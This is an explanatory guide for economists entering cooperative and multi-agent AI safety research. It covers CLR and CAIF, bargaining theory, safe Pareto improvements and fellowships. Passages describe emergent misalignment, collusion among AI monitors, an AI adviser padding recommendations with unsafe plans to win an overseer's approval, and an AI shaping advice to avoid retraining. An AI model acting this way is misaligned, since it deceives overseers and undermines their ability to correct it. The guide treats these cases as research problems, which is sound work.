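# Game theory and economics as a route into multi-agent and cooperative AI safety

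## What do the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation advise, and why?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use it to analyse auctions and wage negotiations, and political scientists to analyse wars. Some AI safety researchers apply it to AI systems because they expect people, companies and governments to let such systems bargain, trade and make threats on their behalf. They use the term multi-agent risk for harm that arises from the interaction of several AI systems, even if each works as its owner intends. Cooperative AI is the wider field of research on making AI systems able and disposed to cooperate with each other and with people, and on using AI to help people cooperate.

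The organisations most closely associated with this work are the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research charity, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which funds research. Both welcome people trained in game theory or economics. That alone does not show that such people have a comparative advantage here, meaning that they would give up less than others by doing this work.

A person can have a comparative advantage in a job without being the best at it. Suppose that in one year a machine-learning engineer could produce either 4 useful results on AI bargaining or 8 useful experiments on language models, while an economist could produce either 3 results or 2 experiments. The engineer is better at both jobs, but gives up two experiments for each bargaining result, while the economist gives up only two-thirds of one. If the economist works on bargaining and the engineer runs experiments,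 they produce 3 results and 8 experiments in the year. If the engineer produced the 3 results instead, that would take nine months, and the two would complete only 4 experiments, even with the economist running experiments all year.

The arithmetic shows who should do the theory if somebody does it, but not whether anybody should. If a bargaining result is worth less than two-thirds of an experiment, the economist also does more good by running experiments, even at a slower pace. Real economists have other options too, and one of those might do more good than either job.

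### Why capable agents might still fight

Bargaining is a mixed-motive interaction, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Clifton (2020) uses the game of Chicken to illustrate the problem in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda that set CLR's direction for several years. Two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other 1. If neither swerves, each scores −10.

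An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing strategy alone. In two of Chicken's equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third, both drivers randomise. With these scores, each drives on one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. The drivers can know the equilibria and still not know which one to play, and if each plays for the one they prefer, they crash.

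A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has made a credible commitment, which means limiting one's own future actions in a way that others have reason to believe. The other driver's best reply is to swerve. Both drivers therefore have a reason to throw the wheel out first, and if both do it at once, neither can prevent the crash. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could rush into commitments in the same way, for example by binding themselves to carry out a threat. AI systems may also be able to commit in ways humans can't, since they might rewrite themselves or let others inspect their workings.

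The crash is a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that all parties like less than some deal they could have made. War is the standard example, and it is puzzling because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Clifton discusses three explanations from the political scientist James Fearon. The sides may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide.

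Clifton thinks the last of these is the weakest, because rivals can sometimes settle a dispute without dividing what they want. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each of two countries. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. The expected gain from war is therefore 40 for the stronger country and 20 for the weaker. If both trust a simulator that reproduces those odds, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory, which raises their expected gains to 60 and 40. But the loser of the simulation gets nothing and could still gain, on average, by starting the real war. The scheme therefore needs a credible commitment to honour the result, which is why commitment and private information remain the leading explanations.

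In a 2021 overview of its multi-agent work, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) added other causes, including misread signals, incompatible commitments and a wish to harm. Of these, only the wish to harm would be a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The others could lead AI systems that faithfully serve different owners into conflict, however intelligent the systems were. CLR conceded in the overview that "some very smart people disagree" about how likely this is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's survey, is broader and divides the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

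### Two related organisations with different aims

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It started as a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, and became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. CLR lists individual donors, the grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. It is small, spending £2.36 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission.

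The Center on Long-Term Risk aims to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Threats connect this aim to game theory. A threat works by promising what its target most wants to avoid, so the natural threat against someone who cares about suffering is to cause it. In the preface to its 2020 agenda, the center suggested that threats of this kind, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI help, may be "among the largest sources of expected suffering".

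The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began in 2021, when the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit that has since become Macroscopic Ventures, committed $15 million to it. CAIF says its mission is to support research to "improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all", which covers benefits as well as dangers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a founding text of the field, covers tools that help people cooperate, with examples ranging from scheduling meetings to pandemics. In August 2026, CAIF published lessons on its blog from a workshop on AI for democracy, a subject that doesn't obviously belong in a programme focused on s-risks.

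CAIF's staff share CLR's concern that cooperative skill can do harm as well as good. An agent that can commit to a contract can also commit to a threat, so the foundation favours research that advances the beneficial uses faster than the harmful ones. It concentrates on mixed-motive settings partly because companies already have commercial reasons to make AI agents work well in fully cooperative settings, as its *Mixed Motive Settings* course unit explains.

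The two organisations also share people and money, so their agreement that this work matters is weaker evidence than two independent endorsements would be. CLR helped to found CAIF. The Center for Emerging Risk Research funded CAIF in 2021, and that year CLR was advising that funder on which grants to make. The funder had at least $45 million, all of it meant for reducing s-risks. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda and ran CLR until January 2025, is now a CAIF trustee and a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures. But CAIF also has support from well outside this circle. Its trustees include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and in June 2026 it launched a $10 million funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA.

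### What each says about backgrounds

CLR appealed most directly to economists and game theorists in summer 2026, when it announced an online course, the *Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes every party better off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. CLR listed game theory, mathematics or statistics, economics, decision theory (the study of rational choice), analytic or formal philosophy, computer science and theoretical physics as useful backgrounds, but did not require expertise in any of them. It also described helping SPIs go well as "one of the most impactful career paths", but only for people who sympathise with its general priorities and have relevant skills.

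That list includes both economics and theoretical physics, so CLR probably doesn't regard economists as uniquely suited. It seems to want people who can build formal models and find the flaws in them. CLR's *Career advice* page does not rank fields. It offers calls to people who know the basic arguments about s-risks and either share CLR's priorities or have other reasons to work on them, and it refers anyone who wants general advice to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

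CAIF asks for even less. It expects little prior knowledge from people taking its *Introduction to Cooperative AI* course, which is open to "diverse backgrounds and career stages". Past participants include an economics PhD student, a software engineer and a freelance journalist.

Neither organisation uses the phrase "comparative advantage" in these calls. Stronger hints appear in CLR's older documents. Clifton tagged each part of the 2020 agenda with the fields most relevant to it:

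| Part of the 2020 agenda | Fields |
|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Public policy, international relations, game theory, AI |
| Credibility | Game theory, behavioural economics, AI |
| Peaceful bargaining | Game theory, international relations, AI |
| Contemporary AI architectures | Machine learning, game theory |
| Humans in the loop | Machine learning, behavioural economics |
| Foundations of rational agency | Formal epistemology, philosophical decision theory, AI |

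AI or machine learning appears in all six rows, game theory in four and behavioural economics in two. So even at its most game-theoretic, CLR was describing work for people or teams who would combine game theory with AI or machine learning.

The calls from those years were also open to outsiders. On its 2020 *Priority areas* page, now archived, CLR put multi-agent systems first but promised to consider good work on s-risks "regardless of your background". In its 2021 hiring call, CLR wrote that smart, curious generalists could contribute substantially without formal training in any related field.

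The 2021 overview comes closer to an argument from scarcity. In it, CLR wrote that people interested in AI safety lacked expertise in multi-agent systems, partly because the subject draws on so many disciplines and partly because the field had concentrated on single systems. Such a shortage would make an economist's contribution valuable. But CLR proposed helping people already interested in AI safety learn about the overlap between machine learning, game theory and safety, and did not argue that established game theorists should change jobs.

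The source that comes closest to the full claim is *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter for economists by the economist Gillian Hadfield, who chairs CAIF's board, and Andrew Koh of MIT. Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that economists have "particular expertise in modeling, measuring, and designing incentives" and consider them well placed to study what happens when AI agents interact across an economy. For example, independent pricing algorithms in laboratory and real markets have learned to hold prices above the competitive level, a problem economists have long studied among human sellers. Hadfield and Koh reject simply relabelling the humans in existing models as AI, because small differences in behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another.

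This is Hadfield and Koh's view, and CAIF has not adopted it as advice. It is a claim about skill that leaves out what economists would give up, so nobody can infer a comparative advantage from it.

### How CLR's work has changed

CLR's 2020 agenda is a poor guide to its present work. As late as 2023, its fellowship call offered mentors in open-source game theory (games whose players can read some or all of each other's source code), bargaining and decision theory. By 2025, CLR was advertising the same fellowship as ["s-risk motivated empirical AI safety research"](Center on Long-Term Risk (2025)).

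In between, Clifton had stepped down as executive director (January 2025) and one of his two successors had left (August 2025), according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

The larger of CLR's two current research streams is empirical. It studies the "personas", or characters, that language models take on, and how these acquire malicious traits such as spite or sadism. It grew out of work on emergent misalignment, to which CLR staff contributed. In that work, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then produced malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. CLR staff have since led work on inoculation prompting, in which researchers add an instruction during training that deliberately brings out a bad trait. The model then shows less of that trait when the instruction is absent.

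This stream is connected to the older agenda. CLR's 2021 list of causes of conflict already included a wish to harm, and CLR has studied whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful more generally, in a project CAIF partly funded. The daily work, however, is training and testing language models. For this stream, CLR looked mainly for research experience in its 2026 fellowship call, preferably with such models.

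The smaller stream, on SPIs, continues the 2020 agenda most directly, as CLR's *Research* page confirms. CLR estimated that the whole area had about 2.5 full-time workers in 2026. In its *Summer Update 2026*, it said "very limited capacity" was holding up progress, and six of that summer's eight fellows were working on personas and one on SPIs. Besides theoretical work on SPIs, CLR wants tests of how language models reason about them and ways to automate the research.

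These numbers support CLR's case for recruiting, because one more capable theorist would noticeably enlarge the SPI effort. They also support the opposite reading, because CLR has given most of its own recent fellowship places to work for which machine-learning engineers are better prepared than theorists.

### Others who now recruit economists

The appeal now also comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has published research problems for people trained in microeconomic theory. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide on the EA Forum, directs readers to those problems for work on both alignment and interactions among AI agents.

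*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* comes closest to general career advice for this audience. It starts with the reader's moral views, such as how much weight future people deserve, then moves to choosing a risk and then a research question. It links miscoordination, conflict and collusion among AI agents to a rich economic literature. It is weak evidence that economists would succeed at such work, because it is a draft open to revision and language models generated some of its suggested questions.

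The guide's breadth matters more for comparative advantage. Besides multi-agent risk, it covers inequality, market concentration, the erosion of democratic institutions and the gradual loss of human influence over the economy. An economist could work on any of these other topics without first learning how AI systems bargain, so each is an alternative to weigh against moving into cooperative AI.

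## Which open problems suit this training, and where does standard theory run out?

Economists learn to ask where each party's incentives lead, and this can matter even when AI systems have almost exactly the goals people want. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI systems that each supply part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each system values the quality of the service, as people do, but also gets a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower-quality part, or 2 if they tie.

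If both choose 7, each scores 9. A system that drops to 6 scores 10, so the other does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, and it leaves people with a worthless service. On a longer quality scale, the systems still end up at 0 even if the bonus is tiny by comparison.

This prediction assumes that AI systems will end up in equilibrium. Economic theory often assumes the same of people and firms, and usually also assumes that they can't read each other's minds or rewrite their own. AI systems may break these assumptions, so an economist can start quickly on the problems below but can't just apply the textbook answers.

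### Bargaining when one side knows more

Suppose A and B must divide 100. If they fail to agree, they fight for all of it, which reduces each side's payoff by 20. A strong B wins 60% of fights and a weak B wins 30%, so fighting is worth 40 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. B knows its own strength, but A knows only that B is strong with probability 0.3. A makes one final offer, and B accepts anything at least as good as fighting.

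| What happens | A's payoff if B is weak | A's payoff if B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A offers 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A offers 10 | 90 | 20, after a fight | 69 |
| B proves its strength and A offers just enough | 90 | 60 | 81 |

Without proof, A does best by offering 10 and accepting a 30% chance of a fight. A would make the safe offer only if the chance of facing a strong B were above three in seven. With proof, nobody fights, and A gains 12 points. This gain equals the expected waste without proof, since a fight destroys 40 points in total and had a 30% chance of happening.

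Economists have a large body of theory on when people reveal such facts. In the theory of verifiable disclosure, which goes back to Paul Milgrom's work in 1981, a weak B can't hide by staying silent, because a strong B would offer proof. In this example, though, a strong B gets 40 either way, so A would have to add a little to give it a reason to offer proof.

Human rivals often can't convincingly prove claims about themselves, but an AI system might let a rival inspect its code or run a copy of it. This is still mostly a future possibility. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists, among the capabilities AIs "might develop", interpretability tools that would make commitments verifiable. One open question is how an agent could prove a single fact about itself without exposing the rest, since the code that shows its strength might also show a rival where to attack.

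DiGiovanni, who wrote CLR's agenda on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), leaves private information out of the model and doesn't expect that including it would change which remedies look best. Continuing the example gives some reason to doubt this.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Suppose A and B agree to settle any failed bargain by a contest that has the same odds as a fight but reduces each side's payoff by only 5. Both promise to bargain as before. A still offers 10, which a weak B accepts and a strong B refuses. The strong B now gets 55 instead of 40, and A gets 35 instead of 20, which raises A's average from 69 to 73.5. If both keep their promise, the scheme can't hurt either side, whatever their original strategies were, because it only raises their payoffs when bargaining fails.

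But a weak B, who gets 10 by accepting, would now get 25 by refusing. If weak Bs refuse too, A's average falls to 56. A could respond by offering 25, but would still average only 63, less than without the scheme. So A should reject the scheme unless B can credibly commit to keeping its original strategy. Even reading B's code might not assure A of this, because B could feed the code a false report of its strength.

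A is also tempted to take more risk. If B were equally likely to be strong or weak, A would originally make the safe offer of 40. Once failure does less harm, offering 10 gives A an average of 62.5, compared with 60 from the safe offer, so A would switch and a weak B would get 10 instead of 40. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when they bear less of the loss.

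Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalize the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, players delegate a game to representatives, whom they would normally tell to play as well as they can. The players can instead agree to restrict the representatives' options and give them different goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask when such instructions guarantee that every player does at least as well as under the normal instructions, without anyone having to estimate how the representatives will play.

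The game of Chicken shows how this can work. Two owners put their drivers in foam cars, in which a crash does 2 units of damage instead of 10, and tell them to drive as though it still did 10. The drivers face the same problem as before, so they should crash just as often, but each crash does a fifth of the damage. The owners don't need to know how often the drivers will crash. In a talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) seminar, the computer scientist Nathaniel Sauerberg described such commitments as leaving the game strategically equivalent but with better payoffs.

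Let *p* stand for the parties' original strategies and *f* for a change to them. Then *f* is an SPI over a set of possible strategies if, for every *p* in that set, each party does at least as well under *f(p)* as under *p*. The set matters because a change may be safe for some original strategies and harmful for others.

The idea grew out of work on threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. An agent with a surrogate goal adopts an extra concern, such as the safety of a worthless token, so that others will threaten the token instead of what the agent originally cared about. If a threat fails and the threatener carries it out, only the token is destroyed. For this to work, the agent must be as likely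 to give in to threats against the token as to the original kind, and the new threats must be slightly easier for the threatener to carry out.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each party must also want to adopt it. Parties may disagree about which SPI to use. A might insist on a contest in which A loses 1 and B loses 9, while B insists on the reverse. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves this problem by proving that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player has reason to use a strategy that guarantees them at least the payoff they would get from their least preferred efficient deal.

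That guarantee wouldn't stop the two sides in the example from fighting, because the efficient deal that A likes least gives B all 100, and fighting is worth more than nothing to both sides. It helps with wars so destructive that each side would rather surrender everything. The proof also assumes that agents commit independently and can check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni adds that one of the 2024 paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Finding and repairing such faults suits anyone who works well with proofs, including many mathematicians who have never studied economics.

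Some safe Pareto improvements may need less inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. In one version, the players promise to let the result of a "token game", whose moves mean nothing in themselves, decide what they do in the real game. They play the token game first, then the real one, so everyone can see whether a player broke the promise.

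CLR published its agenda in April 2026, after outside experts at a February workshop stressed the need for clearer concepts. The agenda's conceptual workstream fits an economist better than those on testing language models and automating research. Its researchers ask when agents would choose SPIs and how early decisions might rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war then left no humans to ask, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The researchers also plan to write a case for AI companies to keep the option of SPIs open.

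A central open question is which assurance B should insist on against moral hazard, the risk that agreeing to an SPI will lead A to demand more. DiGiovanni offers two standards. Under "participation independence", A demands the same as if B had refused to take part. Under "foreknowledge independence", A demands the same as if A had known in advance that B would refuse. Suppose A demands 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had A known that B would refuse. A then meets the first standard and fails the second. The choice of standard affects whether an AI must adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment.

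### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's numbers, each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the other 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so standard theory predicts that both will defect.

In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on program equilibrium, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. The programs read each other's code and then make the moves. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so they cooperate and each player scores 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched scores at most 1. Neither gains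 by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and have no reputation to protect.

The equilibrium is fragile because both programs defect if they differ by even one character. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates without simulating 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, but every layer has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain eventually ends and both cooperate. A player who submits "always defect" against this program gets an average payoff of only 1.03.

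Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes such proofs possible even though the reasoning looks circular. The UK AI Security Institute's list of research problems, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, directs economists to the open problems on such games that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell published in 2022. The institute hopes that work on them will show how much agents need to see of each other's workings to encourage cooperation or discourage collusion. Collusion matters because some safety proposals rely on one AI to monitor another.

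These results show that cooperation between transparent programs is possible, but not that it is likely. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on it even when the players could read each other's programs. The theory also assumes that sensible designers pick the programs, and it offers little guidance on how an AI system should reason once it is in such a game.

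An AI system might play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, but evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because a copy that cooperates has strong evidence that the other will too. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, and standard economics courses teach little that would settle them.

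Standard predictions can also change when one player can simulate another. Suppose one player can send another $10, which is tripled to $30, and the second player can send some of it back. Standard theory predicts that the second will return nothing, so the first will send nothing. But an AI that receives the $30 may be in a simulation that the first player is running as a test. If so, it should return a good share so that the first player makes the real transfer. The probability it should assign to this depends partly on how often the first player runs simulations, which is itself a strategic choice.

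### Hasty commitments

Economists usually ignore threats that nobody would want to carry out. Suppose A knows that B is weak, and B threatens to fight unless it gets 49. If A offers 20, B does better to accept, since fighting would get it only 10, so the threat looks empty. Subgame perfection, a standard refinement of equilibrium, rules out plans that rest on such threats. But if B had bound itself to fight, A would do better to pay the 49 and keep 51, since fighting would leave it with 50. AISI therefore asks what should replace subgame perfection when AI systems can commit credibly.

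As in Chicken, each side has a reason to commit first, and researchers call the resulting rush a commitment race. In his agenda, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni explains why a careful agent might choose not to look before it commits, even though looking seems to be a way to avoid this. Suppose Alice registers her bargaining program on a server where Bob can read it. Alice may reason that if Bob looks, he probably means to adapt to her demands, so her program should demand more if he has looked. Bob can foresee this. Suppose he expects to get 30 if he looks. If he commits blindly to demanding 50, he expects a three-in-four chance of getting it and a one-in-four chance of a fight that leaves him with 10. Committing blindly would then get him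 40 on average, so he may prefer it, and Alice may reason in the same way.

A promise to back down if the demands clash has the same problem, because Alice can demand more from programs that back down. DiGiovanni also doubts that AIs will reliably coordinate by reasoning alike, because two agents could accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or have different evidence.

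DiGiovanni concludes that equilibrium is a poor prediction for such bargains, because the best response depends on what the other side does, and these agents have reasons to avoid finding that out. One objection is that rational players learn to predict each other, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer argued formally in 1993. DiGiovanni answers that behaviour in earlier, smaller dealings may be little help in predicting behaviour in a new one with far higher stakes. This answer is convincing for rare, enormous bargains but much weaker for routine ones, such as pricing, where AI agents may meet thousands of times.

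Economists can build on epistemic game theory, the study of what players believe about each other. Researchers in that field have questioned the equilibrium assumption for decades. The open question is which beliefs AI bargainers could plausibly hold about one another, and which of those beliefs would lead them to fight.

### Advisers and contracts

Information design is the study of how someone who knows more chooses what to reveal. Suppose that 30 of every 100 plans are safe, and that an overseer approves a plan only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. An AI adviser can identify the safe plans, but its goal is to get as many plans approved as possible. The overseer would approve 30 if the adviser honestly reported which were safe, but none if it recommended all 100, because the overseer would learn nothing from the advice.

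The adviser does best by recommending all 30 safe plans and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the recommended plans are then safe, which is just enough for the overseer to approve all 60. This works even if the overseer knows exactly what the adviser is doing. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of persuasion in 2011. AISI asks whether an overseer could change the rules to get more information from a misaligned AI.

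The overseer could set a stricter standard. If it requires plans to be at least 75% likely to be safe, the adviser can get only 10 unsafe plans approved. But the overseer must then reject a plan that is 60% likely to be safe, even though it would be worth approving, so this remedy also needs a credible commitment. The standard could also block an honest adviser who makes mistakes. If that adviser's recommendations were right only 70% of the time, the overseer would approve nothing.

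Developers can retrain an AI adviser after seeing its advice, and so change its objectives. Most economic models leave out this difference from human advisers. An AI that anticipates retraining may shape its advice to avoid it. AISI asks how such anticipation would affect debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

A related problem in mechanism design, the choice of rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result, is that the designer may not know everything an AI can do. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that when an employer doesn't know all of a worker's options, the contract that guarantees the employer the most is linear, paying the worker a fixed share of output.

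Suppose the worker gets half of the output, and the employer knows of one option, which produces 100 on average and costs the worker 10 in effort. That option leaves the worker 40, so the worker will choose an option the employer doesn't know about only if it also leaves at least 40. Its output must then average at least 80. The employer therefore keeps at least 40 on average, whichever option the worker chooses.

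This reasoning fails once the worker can do severe harm. Suppose a hidden option produces 200 nine times in ten and loses 10,000 otherwise. If the employer can't charge the worker for losses, the worker gets 100 nine times in ten, or 90 on average, and prefers the hidden option as long as it takes little effort. The employer loses 910 on average. Fines might deter a person or a company, but it isn't clear what would count as a fine for an AI system, especially one that wanted the disaster.

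AISI asks which mechanism is best when reducing the chance of harm makes the AI less useful. Denying an AI any access that could cause large losses would restore some guarantee, but would also prevent useful work that needs the same access. AISI also suggests studying AIs trained to care little about the future. Such an AI has less reason to gather power to use later, but may be worse at work that takes a long time to produce results.

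## What else must be learned, and who gets in?

An economist with training in formal theory already has most of the skills for studying safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expected only basic familiarity with game theory and AI safety for its August 2026 online course on SPIs. It described the readings as fairly technical but without very advanced mathematics. The most formal readings were the 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé and the first four sections of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper. A graduate course in game theory is good preparation for both.

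CLR also listed skills that would help, including building and criticising models of unfamiliar systems, reasoning about incentives, working out which conditions are necessary or sufficient for an outcome, and making rough intuitions precise. Economic theorists practise all of these. For participants who chose the empirical option in the final week, CLR added experimental design and the ability to see what a test really measures.

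The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) set no minimum qualifications for its 2026 Summer Research Fellowship, but the bar is higher for its larger, empirical research stream, where it prefers people with research experience. It counted university projects, independent work and earlier fellowships such as MATS, a research training programme, as experience. Applicants who passed the early stages did a paid research test of about eight hours, and those seeking empirical roles presented their results in an interview. An economist could get through this selection process without a computing degree, but would need to show technical skill in some other way.

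### What economists usually lack

Few economics degrees teach students to run experiments on language models. Experimental economists know how to design a fair comparison, but some of their methods don't carry over. They pay participants according to their choices so that the outcome matters to the participants, and nobody can pay a language model in the same sense. The famous games also probably appear many times in a model's training text. A model may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because it recognises the puzzle, then behave differently in a business negotiation with the same payoffs.

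Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model makes reckless commitments, a question close to one CLR has begun testing. In 60 of 100 negotiations, the model binds itself to a demand even though the other side may be doing the same. To judge whether this is reckless, the researcher needs a comparison, such as 100 negotiations in which the other side can't commit and binding oneself first is safe. If the model commits 90 times in the safe version, it is responding to the danger, though perhaps not enough. If it commits 60 times in both, it is probably ignoring the danger. The researcher should also reword the instructions, because wording alone can change what a model does.

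Multi-agent reinforcement learning is further from an economist's usual training. In it, several programs share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Since they all keep changing, the best behaviour for each can change too, and the group may settle into a bad equilibrium or never settle. A proof that a cooperative equilibrium exists therefore doesn't show that learning programs will find it.

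An economist could start with AI and leave the harder engineering until a project needs it. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) runs an introductory course that takes 36 to 44 hours over eight weeks and covers game theory, large systems of agents, the infrastructure they use and the ways cooperative AI could backfire. An economist could move quickly through the game theory and spend the time saved on the rest.

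The next step could be one small experiment in which two language models play a bargaining game the economist already understands. Running it would show the economist whether they enjoy the work, and the write-up would be useful in applications. For example, applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Summer School 2026* had to submit something they had written in the previous two years on cooperative AI or a related topic. A thoughtful blog post or research proposal was as acceptable as a published paper.

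After that, the economist could specialise. Someone drawn to theory could work through the SPI literature, for which CLR's course allowed 20 to 28 hours. Studying what agents learn from one another would require reinforcement learning, which takes much longer to learn. The economist could also work with a machine-learning researcher instead of learning all of it alone.

### Choosing a research question

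The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) ends its introductory course with *Prioritisation*, a unit on choosing what to work on. Participants watch a 2024 talk by Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, and then spend an hour drafting a personal research agenda. They write down how their research would do good (its "theory of change"), how it fits with other people's work, and how each of their projects serves the agenda.

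An economist who wants to study moral hazard in SPIs might hope that a proof will identify which promises stop an AI from demanding more once failure is less harmful, that CLR will turn the result into a test for language models, and that an AI company will run the test before releasing a model. If no company would run it, the proof might still be publishable but would do little to prevent conflict. By writing out these steps, the economist can see the need to talk to people at AI companies before spending a year on the proof.

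Hammond returned to the subject at the 2026 summer school, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026). He told researchers to consider how future AI capabilities could change a problem's importance, and whether their results could backfire or be used for harm. He named three promising areas: multi-agent evaluations, collusion between AI systems, and "agentic inequality", meaning unequal access to capable AI agents. Economists have long studied collusion and inequality.

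Some promising topics are not eligible for certain funding, though. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and its partners exclude agentic inequality from their $10 million funding call because they consider it a distinct agenda. CAIF also generally won't consider work on aligning one AI system with one person, according to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* page. That probably rules out some of the problems that suit economists best, including many of the UK AI Security Institute's problems about a single adviser and its overseer, or a single worker and its employer.

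CAIF judges proposals for the PhD fellowship on likely impact, feasibility, risks and neglectedness. To assess neglectedness, it asks how likely very similar work is to happen soon anyway. An economist with an unusual skill might do well on that criterion. But none of the criteria covers what the applicant would otherwise be doing, so winning a place is not evidence of comparative advantage.

### Courses, fellowships and grants

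The programmes range from a few hours a week to full-time jobs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Affiliates Program* employs researchers to pursue their own ideas about s-risks, and each normally meets weekly with a research manager. The Cooperative AI Foundation supported a fellowship in Cape Town that accepted about one applicant in a hundred, according to its *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026). The University of Cape Town's *Cooperative Research AI Fellowship* (2025) notice invited people at any career stage, including professors changing field.

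Larger grants come from a joint call (Schmidt Sciences, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*) and from a fund that awarded over £27 million in its first round (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*).

| Programme | Purpose | Length | Money | Intake | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk: Summer Research Fellowship | Mentored research and a test of fit | 8 weeks | £4,925 a month in 2026 | 8 in 2026 | Applications open in March 2027 |
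| Center on Long-Term Risk: SPI Fundamentals Program | Introduction to SPIs | 4 weeks, 5–7 hours a week | Optional paid project in a fifth week | – | Closed; last ran in August 2026 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk: Research Affiliates | Independent research on s-risks | 1 year, renewable | Employment contract | – | Open |
| Cooperative AI Foundation: PhD Fellowship | Support for doctoral research | 1 year, extendable | $7,600 a year for research costs and wellbeing | 14 in 2026 | Closes 20 December 2026; decisions due by end of January |
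| Cooperative AI Foundation: summer school | Advanced talks and team projects | 5 days | Fee of £275 or £550, with waivers | 45 in 2026 | Closed; last ran in August 2026 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation: introductory course | Overview of the field | 8 weeks, 4.5–5.5 hours a week | – | – | Closed; last ran in July and August 2026 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation: Cape Town fellowship | Mentored research | 3 months | $3,000 a month, housing and flights | 10 in 2026 | Ended in April 2026 |
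| Schmidt Sciences and partners: $10 million call | Research on interacting AI agents | 1–2 years | Up to $1 million per project | – | Closed in August 2026; decisions due in autumn |
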